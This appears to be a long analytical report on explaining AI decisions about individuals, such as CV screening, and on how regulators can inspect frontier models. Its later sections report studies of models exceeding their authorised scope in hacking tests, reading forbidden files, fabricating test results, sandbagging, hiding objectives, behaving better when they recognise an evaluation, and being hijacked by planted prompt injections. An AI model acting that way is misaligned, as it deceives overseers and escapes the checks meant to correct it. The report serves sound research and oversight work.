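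There is encouraging but limited evidence that simple models predict about as accurately as complex ones. Bordt and colleagues found that linear regression performed about as well as a random forest on the diabetes data, and that the two had similarly low error rates on a breast cancer dataset. Both datasets are small and medical, so Jabbari's experiments on credit and income data are more relevant. They grouped logistic regressions, which are simple linear models, with neural networks of similar accuracy. This suggests the simple models weren't far behind, although the experiments weren't designed to compare them. Together with Rudin's results on rearrest and power failures, these findings make a large loss of accuracy seem unlikely for tables with a modest number of meaningful features. Retail banks have also long used linear scorecards, according to Hinns and colleagues, and presumably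 wouldn't have done so if it lost them much money.

In other settings, a simple model could be both less accurate and more arbitrary. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that in medical prediction, when larger models are more accurate, their predictions also conflict less. A hospital that switched to a simple model to get clearer explanations might get more wrong predictions, and more that depended on which model it happened to choose. A lender could find out whether it faces this trade-off by training both kinds of model on its own past loans. It would be reasonable to expect a lender to do this before telling applicants that its model is too complex to explain.

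## Explaining a language model's decision about one person

A loan model works from a fixed table, so a bank can at least list the facts that went into the score. A language model works from the whole text of the analyst's CV, and any word in it might affect the decision, as might the layout or the order of the jobs. So might something the CV doesn't state, such as a year of parental leave that shows only as a gap between two dates.

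Researchers have adapted explanation methods designed for tables to work on text. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) uses a local linear explanation to give each word of a prompt a weight. This could show that the word "Excel" counted in the analyst's favour. But the missing year has no word in the prompt, so at best the method would put some weight on the dates around it.

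The output also varies. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same CV can therefore pass on one run and fail on another.

The model also has no fixed list of criteria. The bank can write criteria into the instructions, but the model may respond to other things. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) described invented candidates in several ways, changing the presentation but not the qualifications. The open model that was best at picking the stronger of two candidates still reversed 29.6% of its choices when only the presentation changed. Another reversed 41.4%. Both models are small, and frontier models may be more consistent.

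Someone who wants to explain the analyst's rejection can edit the CV and rerun the model, read the reasoning it generated, prompt it afterwards for an explanation, or trace its internal activations.

### Editing the CV and rerunning the model

Suppose the screening product judges each CV separately and either passes it to a recruiter or rejects it. The product provider still has the same model, the instructions and the analyst's CV. It runs the original CV 200 times, and the model rejects it 140 times. It then removes only the employment gap and runs the edited CV 200 times, and the model rejects it 90 times.

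The rejection rate falls from 70% to 45%, a difference of 25 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.048

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 9 points either way, so the 95% interval runs from about 16 to 34 points. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. With this model, these instructions and this CV, the gap makes rejection considerably more likely.

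The test doesn't show that the gap caused the analyst's rejection, because the model rejects the CV 45% of the time even without the gap. Of 100 applicants with this same CV, about 70 would be rejected, and about 45 would be rejected if the gap were removed. The gap must therefore account for at least 25 of the 70 rejections, or 36%. It can't account for more than 55, or 79%, because only 55 applicants would have passed without it. More reruns would make these two limits more exact but wouldn't bring them closer together, because nobody can replay the original random draw with a different CV.

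The bank could truthfully write that the gap made rejection more likely, but not that the analyst would have passed without it. It should also disclose that the same CV passed in 60 of the 200 runs, which the analyst may find more objectionable.

The provider could set the model to always choose the most probable text. Results would then mostly repeat, and a single rerun would usually show whether removing the gap changes the decision. But like fixing the random numbers in SHAP, this would only hide the arbitrariness, because a borderline CV could still fail over one reworded sentence.

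The edit should also change only the gap. Extending the previous job to fill it adds a year of experience, and deleting the dates may make the CV look evasive. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model check edits of this kind, and discarded 42% of the factors they had planned to test because the edits changed too much else. Given Chen and Xiao's results, the provider should also test a harmless change, such as rewording a hobby. If that moved the rejection rate by 20 points, the 25 points for the gap would be weak evidence that the gap itself mattered. If the provider tries 20 edits that have no real effect, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

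The analyst's most useful edit would be to correct the extracted record from "unemployed" to "parental leave". If rejections then became much rarer, the analyst would have good evidence that the software's mistake mattered.

Reruns are harder if the product compares candidates with each other. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that when a model chooses between two CVs, the order in which it receives them significantly affects its choice. To repeat a comparison, the provider would have to keep the other applicants' CVs and their order, which raises the same privacy problem as in the case about CK's phone contract.

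Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent looks for odd behaviour in a model and tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, at a cost of about $1–2 per investigation. For example, in 26 of 30 runs, Gemma 3, an open model from Google, misstated what a short piece of code does. After the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 runs.

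Thirty runs are enough for an effect that large, but in the analyst's case they would give an interval from about 1 to 49 points. At the prices Karvonen and colleagues quote for a leading model, 400 runs would cost about $6, assuming 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 200 of output per run. Long written reasoning would raise the cost. Hopkins and colleagues may be right that companies won't make so many queries voluntarily, but a bank could hardly argue that they cost too much.

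If nobody can query the model freely, a company can look for patterns in decisions it already has. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) does this to estimate the importance of individual words for a commercial model that picked out IT workers from a set of CVs. Such patterns may suggest what to investigate, but words that often appear in rejected CVs may not have caused the rejections.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

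Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. It is easy to read, even without access to the model. It can also expose mistakes. For example, if it contains the words "unemployed since 2023", the analyst can see the error at once.

A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. Researchers test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and others at Anthropic, 2025) tested six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended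 to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. How often the models mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so a bank's choice of model matters greatly. These figures are uncertain because three ways of judging whether a text mentions a hint gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

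Planted hints are artificial, but hiring experiments have produced similar results. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models 111 real CVs from IT workers and varied the names to signal race and sex. The instructions always warned against discrimination. In a simple version of the task, the models showed almost no bias. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring black candidates over white ones and women over men.

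Karvonen and Marks found no reasoning that mentioned race or sex, either through keyword searches or a review by GPT-4o. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, in a setting where it selected black and female candidates for interview 10–11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, the decision changed when the name did, but the reasoning never mentioned any influence from the name. Some of those decisions may have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence to mention. But chance can't explain the overall difference in interview rates, and a rejected white man would have read only that he supposedly lacked experience.

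Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such factors. A language model reads some CVs and suggests what might sway a decision, and the software then creates paired versions that differ in that factor. They tested seven models on 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions. Five models favoured women and five favoured black-sounding names, by about 3–5 points, while citing the factor in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers for a job that didn't call for Spanish. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Mentioning the factor so often would make bias easier for an auditor to notice, though it didn't make the model fairer.

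Roy and colleagues found little or no bias linked to names in four models, using 210 CVs for 14 kinds of job. The studies used different models, CVs and instructions, and Karvonen and Marks showed how much the instructions alone can affect the results. So an employer can't rely on anyone else's results and has to test the product the way it uses it. Roy and colleagues also found that models' decisions often diverged from the justifications they gave, so the mismatch isn't confined to race and sex.

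### Asking the model for its reasons

Without any special access, a recruiter could paste the CV and the decision back into the model and ask why it rejected the analyst. A general question would not explain the decision. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether candidates with employment gaps perform as well as others, and all ten leaned towards yes. But the model in the hypothetical rerun could give the same answer and still mark the analyst down.

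A language model can give misleading answers even when asked about a particular decision. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 was asked to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. With the candidates' sexes swapped and everything else the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never sex.

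Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. A second model lists the concepts in a question, such as age or education, and rewrites the question with each concept changed or removed. They collect 50 answers to each version and measure how far each change shifts the distribution of answers. They also count how often the explanations cite each concept. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, so it is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answers.

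One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had almost no effect on its answers, and never mentioned their wealth, which had a large effect. GPT-4o scored −0.34 on this question. Over 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. With so few questions, the margins of error are too wide to rank the models, but there is no sign that the more capable models gave better explanations.

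Newer models give a more hopeful picture. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as predicting heart disease or whether an employee will quit. An observer, which is another language model, sees one answer and predicts what the first model will do in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The measure is

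gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% to 37%.

Some explanations misled all five observers, who predicted the model's behavior wrongly after reading them in 5–15% of cases. The rate was 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Developers have since replaced these models, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear tendency for larger commercial models to be more faithful, so the replacements are not necessarily better.

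Researchers disagree about whether models have any inside knowledge of their own decisions. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found an advantage, although the models often needed extra training to learn the skill. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) replies that a model naturally handles its own internal representations more easily than another model does, and that this isn't introspection. A test cited in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) found that models predicted the randomness setting of their own output no better than that of other models' output. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

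This debate matters little to the analyst, because an explanation is useful if it leads to correct predictions, whatever its source. Training could make explanations more reliable in this way. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a model's explanation by how well someone can use it to predict the model's behaviour, and *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for mentioning the factors that changed its decision and leaving out those that did not.

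Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the results of their reruns to predict, yes or no, whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Both improved a lot, even on kinds of prompts absent from the training data, but only to about the level of a strong outside model reading the same conversation. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. An applicant would probably find such an explanation very convincing.

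### Tracing the decision inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to trace how it produced a single output. *Circuit Tracing* does this with a replacement model, which approximates parts of the original with components that people can interpret more easily. This produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that led to the output. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) makes the method available for popular open-weight models and says the graphs reveal these steps only partially.

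A CV is a difficult input for this method. When the method was new, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traced a small open model, skipped any prompt longer than 550 characters, and most CVs run to thousands. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated a slow manual step by having a language model group the parts of each graph. In questions about capital cities that required an intermediate step, it found that step in 97 of 100 prompts. Judging a career is much less clear-cut, and even in mathematics, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) could not explain a substantial fraction of models' errors with a related method.

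Other tools put activations into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025), for example, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked it whether a particular edit would change the other model's behaviour. Access to activation oracles or to either of two other such tools didn't improve its predictions. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that the feature caused the behaviour. With such a tool, the analyst might learn that the model had represented both the gap and the rejection, but not whether the gap caused the rejection.

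Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, because a tool that changes them comes close to running the experiment itself. Changing them is where work on models' internals has done most for hiring. To reduce the bias they had found, Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations over texts about black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that tracks race. While the model screens a CV, they adjust each activation v:

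v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The adjustment moves every candidate to the midpoint, and a second adjustment does the same for sex. In four open models, the adjustments cut differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. The method also worked when the only clue to race was a historically black college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

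This could prevent some unfair reasons from affecting the decision, but it wouldn't show the analyst why the model rejected their application. Karvonen and Marks tested it only for race and sex, so we don't know whether it would work for career gaps. An applicant can currently learn more about one decision from reruns than from tracing, and reruns don't require access to the model's weights.

### What an employer needs from the developer

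To run these tests, the bank or the product provider acting for it needs the six things in the table. An ordinary subscription and a two-line rejection on file are not enough.

| Requirement | Purpose | Availability now |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | To test the model that made the decision | Some commercial models have dated versions, such as those that Matton and colleagues tested |
| Full input: instructions, job description, CV text and any retrieved documents | To reproduce what the model received | The product provider can log this itself |
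| Sampling settings | To reproduce the degree of randomness | Available on some services; Young fixed them through an ordinary interface |
| Rerun access after the model's retirement | To test a decision when a complaint comes late | Secure only for open-weight models of which someone keeps a copy |
| Reasoning text or a faithful summary | To find misreadings | Varies; some open-weight models expose the full text |
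| Tested error rate for explanations | To know how often they mislead | Not a standard part of any service |

The exact version matters because language models often judge the same case differently. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgments on 39% of CVs. Versions of the same model probably differ less, but a rerun on a newer version would still explain that version's decision rather than the one the person received.

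Logging the input is mostly up to the product provider. The screening system that Roy and colleagues designed records each assessment. It also separates the CV from the instructions, because applicants sometimes hide commands to the AI in their CVs. An investigator would therefore need the exact text the model received, including anything invisible on the printed page.

The biggest gap is access to models after they are retired. Developers of closed models decide when to withdraw old versions, and customers can't keep a copy. In a dispute as long as CK's, a log of which model was used would be little help if nobody could still run that model. Developers could keep retired versions available to courts and regulators, or deposit them with a trusted third party, for as long as applicants can still bring a claim. Or the product provider could run a standard set of edits on every CV when it is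 rejected and store the results. At $6 per edit, running a single edit for each of the 370 applicants the recruiters never considered would cost about $2,200.

Employers should be suspicious of summaries of the reasoning until someone has tested them. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. A summary could leave out the same kind of information. Developers could check how often a factor in the full reasoning is missing from the summary.

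Developers have had little information to give about error rates. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The method that Mayne and colleagues have since proposed could measure error rates, but the test would have to use the bank's own kind of CVs and instructions. A provider could collect explanations for several hundred test CVs, make the edits that each explanation implies would matter, and report how often the model's behaviour didn't match the explanation. If explanations misled readers 7% of the time, as they did for several of the models tested, a bank that sent one to each of the 370 would mislead about 26 people.

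## What a regulator can learn by inspecting a frontier model

A regulator inspecting the underlying model has to predict how it will behave in millions of tasks that nobody has given it yet, whereas a bank can learn a good deal about one decision by rerunning the analyst's CV a few hundred times. The developer will usually make several claims about the model's future behavior, and these need different kinds of evidence.

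| Developer's claim | What testing inputs and outputs provides | What internal inspection could add |
|---|---|---|
| The model usually behaves well | A good estimate, if the tests resemble real use | A check on whether the model recognises the tests |
| It almost never fails badly | An upper limit on the failure rate | A way to search for inputs that cause failures |
| It lacks a dangerous capability | The best result testers could get from it | Retraining, which can bring out a skill the model doesn't show |
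| It has no hidden aims | Good behaviour, which a model with hidden aims might also produce | Signs of aims or knowledge that its visible text leaves out |
| Its safeguards work | The share of attacks that get through | Evidence of which component failed and why |

A regulator can measure a model's average behaviour most easily. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. The 43 runs were enough to show that the behaviour was common in this test, but not how common it would be when ordinary customers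 use the model with its safeguards on.

Showing that a model can't do something is harder. Anthropic had teams of experts use Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology and chemistry problems to see whether it could stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders thought reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of Anthropic's threshold, but asked what score would have crossed it and doubted the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

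A low score can also mean that the model held back. To check for this in Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had another model grade 800 transcripts of biology and cyber tests, and none looked like deliberate underperformance. But the grader saw only the visible transcripts, where a model that underperformed skilfully might leave no trace. Retraining is a stronger check. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few demonstrations of good work often restored the skill without the password.

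Safeguards have to be tested as part of the complete product. Gray Swan, a security company, built an automated attacker that plants instructions in material an AI agent reads, to try to get the agent to follow them. A strong version succeeded in 56.9% of its attempts against Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, on coding tasks. With an extra safeguard that screens what the agent reads, the rate fell to 12.8%. But with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of them, compared with 38 without the extra safeguard.

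The product passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Without the extra safeguard, every successful attack came through that model, and no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An inspector who had examined only Fable 5.1's weights would have missed this weakness.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

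p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. A regulator would need about 30 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in ten million. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has only a 3% chance of turning up in 3,000 tests, but it would happen about 100 times in ten million uses.

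The tests must also be independent and representative of real use. Fable 5.1 gave 2,826 clean answers, close to the 3,000 needed for a bound of 0.1%, but they came from only 40 scenarios, and the product had already sent the requests that looked most like hacking to another model. The results therefore don't justify that bound for attacks in general. Anthropic's main automated audit of Mythos 5.1 has a similar problem. Its roughly 4,100 investigations used only about 2,100 sets of starting instructions, because two investigator models tried each conversation scenario. If none had found a failure, the bound would be 0.07% for 4,100 independent tests but 0.14% for 2,100. Neither figure would apply directly to ordinary use, because the scenarios are designed to provoke misbehaviour.

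In one of thousands of trials, one of Anthropic's testing partners found that Fable 5.1 had exploited a flaw in the test environment to read files it should not have had access to. Anthropic considered the incident minor, but a smaller test could easily have missed it. The company accepts that no feasible number of investigations could characterise some behaviours well, and calls this "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations".

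White-box access could help an inspector search for failures less randomly, by using gradients to find changes to an input that make a failure more likely. This can prove that a failure exists, but finding none doesn't establish a failure rate, because the search may have missed inputs that cause failures.

### When the model recognises a test

The bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. This may be false if the model's text or activations represent the situation as a test. In that case, more tests of the same kind won't reveal how the model behaves in use, just as measuring more drivers' speeds beside a police car won't reveal how fast they drive elsewhere.

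In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested models in an environment that offered a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, which said the environment was part of a benchmark, reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, and Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a regulator whose tests were as easy to recognize would have measured Fable 5.2's cheating at about a fifth of its rate without that line.

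A perfect score on a safety test is hard to interpret when the model may have recognised the test. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra reportedly discussed grading in its chain of thought in about half of the runs, so the improvement could reflect better judgement, recognition of the test, or both. AISI had a similar difficulty when it replayed its cyber incident. It reported in October that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were in a test.

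A model's recognition that it is being tested isn't new. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often told researchers it knew they were testing it. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes such recognition in the model's text as significantly higher than before. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

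The November card for Mythos 5.2 goes further, because it tries to measure whether recognising a test affects what the model does. An investigator model with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of recognition are connected to a specific choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card barely estimates whether recognition made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A regulator needs this information most, because a model that recognises every test but behaves the same way regardless could still be tested reliably.

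Suppose a model recognises 43% of 3,000 tests as tests and never fails those. Only the other 1,710 are informative, so if the model passes them all too, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.10% to about 0.18%, which is tolerable. But if the tests it recognises are exactly the ones that offer a chance to do serious harm, passing every test puts no bound on how often it would do such harm.

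Developers can't easily train away a model's recognition that it is being evaluated. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described removing every example that showed this recognition from one stage of training. Recognition still rose during the rest of a very short training run.

### How much access outsiders get

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Auditors who have the weights can search for failures using gradients, retrain the model and examine its activations. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have information about the model's development, such as its training data and internal test results, so that they know where to look.

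*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends input-output access as the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can repeat such tests cheaply on any kind of model, and giving them this access is less risky than handing over the weights. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, because the minimum may not be enough. The paper also describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", but that guarantee doesn't hold for a model that acts differently when it recognises a test.

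| Access | What an inspector can do | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, outputs and visible reasoning | Measure behaviour | METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 |
| A version with fewer safeguards | Measure what the model could do if someone removed its protections | AISI's cyber tests of Mythos 5 |
| Internal records and staff | Check the developer's account and choose better tests | METR's October assessment of Anthropic |
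| Weights, activations and retraining | Search for failures, test causes and bring out hidden skills | Developers' own audits; the European Commission can demand this |

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, relied mainly on information from Anthropic when it evaluated Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had 10 business days to run its own tests through a programming interface, and it could see the model's reasoning. That is half the period the EU's code of practice generally considers appropriate, though METR's work wasn't necessarily meant to satisfy the code. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

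For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again had access through an interface and some information from Anthropic. Its published observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before publication, and concern a snapshot labelled "Early". A regulator reading such a summary would need to know how much the model changed afterwards.

METR learned much more when it got more internal information for a separate assessment in October. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Nobody could have found this out by prompting the model. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also warned that if later models misbehave much less, ordinary pre-release tests won't show whether they have really improved. It said settling this would require "deep access to internal systems".

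Developers can also reduce evaluators' access. Anthropic announced in September that, for security reasons, external evaluations must run with its blocking classifiers on, which stop dangerous requests or pass them to an older model. In one outside benchmark, Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5.1 in roughly half of the coding runs, so the testers were partly measuring a different model. Testing with the classifiers on is suitable for judging what a customer can do, but not what a thief could do with stolen weights. Some evaluators still get versions that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

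Even limited outside access has been valuable. Anthropic acknowledged that external evaluators, not its own tests, caught the recent cyber incidents and the case where Fable 5.1 read forbidden files.

### What developers have found inside their models

Developers have access that outsiders lack, so their own audits are the best evidence of what internal inspection adds. Anthropic examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests. It used steering, changing activations along a particular direction while the model ran, much as Karvonen and Marks did with race in CVs. When Anthropic suppressed the direction associated with tests, misaligned behaviour became more common in some scenarios, though the company still released the model. A regulator would want this kind of experiment because it estimates how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, instead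 of just detecting the recognition.

Anthropic returned to the question with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for unspoken recognition by the model that it was being tested, then suppressed that recognition to see whether behaviour changed. *Overview*, a summary of the card, reports that in about 29% of audit transcripts the model privately considered whether it was in a test.

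For the same model, Anthropic also used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can try to name. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, lists features such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to find which features were causally important. An automated pipeline then sampled transcripts during training and flagged those with features linked to deception, cheating or distress (*Section 4b* of the notes). Such a pipeline can sort far more transcripts than people could read. But a name like "guilt" is an interpretation, so a regulator would have to check that the feature doesn't also respond to something harmless.

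A model's internals can provide evidence of what it represented while it misbehaved. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its internals indicated awareness that these were transgressions. Clearer instructions might fix an honest mistake, but they are less likely to work if the model already represents the action as forbidden.

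The September audit of Mythos 5.1 is the clearest example of current practice. Anthropic gave an investigator model a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's activations in words. The investigator looked for places where the descriptions differed from what Mythos 5.1 had written. Another step grouped the findings into patterns, which people then reviewed.

In one transcript, the model rewrote a computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no tools for running code. Descriptions of its activations indicated that it "never actually ran it" and was making up the experiment. The transcript alone was enough to show that the claim was false, but the descriptions added evidence that the model represented it as false. In another transcript, an emotional support conversation, the descriptions referred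 to the exchange as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. That is harder to confirm from outside, though the model later considered in its visible reasoning whether the scenario was a role-play.

Anthropic concluded that these patterns matched those in earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment. A regulator could rely on this conclusion only to a limited extent, because most of the transcripts came from an early snapshot and Anthropic chose ones that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The audit was therefore better suited to explaining known problems than to finding problems that didn't show in the model's behaviour.

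Evidence about behaviour had more influence on Anthropic's decisions. People reading training transcripts noticed that some computer-use exercises rewarded the model for guessing passwords. An audit then flagged about half of the exercises as encouraging or allowing cheating, and Anthropic removed them from future training runs. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the cyber incidents.

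Probes, usually small classifiers trained to detect one property in a model's activations, have a more modest role but can directly affect a test result. In biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used what it calls probes to identify refusals and counted each refusal as a success. This keeps refusals from making the model look less capable than it is, and gives a regulator a conservative upper limit on its performance in these tests.

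None of this proves that a model has no hidden aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, unknown misalignment throughout its models is "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the particular training processes used, and the alignment assessment. Each of these four arguments alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they could fail for different reasons. But the report lists models recognizing tests more widely as a limitation, which could undermine both the assessment and the reassuring experience with earlier models.

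### Planted flaws and simple baselines

Researchers can test an auditing method by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what the flaw is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the systems that rate its answers. Four teams then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only query the model, didn't.

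This supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but four teams is a very small sample. The successful teams also used several approaches, including sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data, so it isn't clear how much the sparse autoencoders helped. A regulator who got the weights but not the data might do worse.

Anthropic later gave the same kind of task to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. The auditing agent did best with tools that generate varied prompts and read the answers, and less well with tools that examine the model's internals. Some tools worked well on their own but didn't help once the agent had to decide how to use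 them.

Among methods that use activations, simple ones have also beaten complicated ones. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe, which just computes a weighted sum of activations, worked better on unfamiliar prompts than probes built on sparse autoencoders, and the team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Karvonen and colleagues similarly found that internal tools did not help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of edits.

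These results are a good reason not to require any particular interpretability tool by law, but a weaker reason to deny regulators access to the weights, since even simple methods such as linear probes, steering and retraining need internal access. Prompting may also work well at finding planted behaviours partly because the models still display them in tests. If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, prompting would lose much of its advantage.

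### What a regulator would need

An inspection that could support a decision about release would need:

- secure access to the weights of the exact version on sale and of a copy without safeguards, with permission to read and change activations and to retrain the copy, preferably on the developer's own computers to reduce the risk of theft;
- tools that a second inspector can rerun, with the code, settings, transcripts and raw results;
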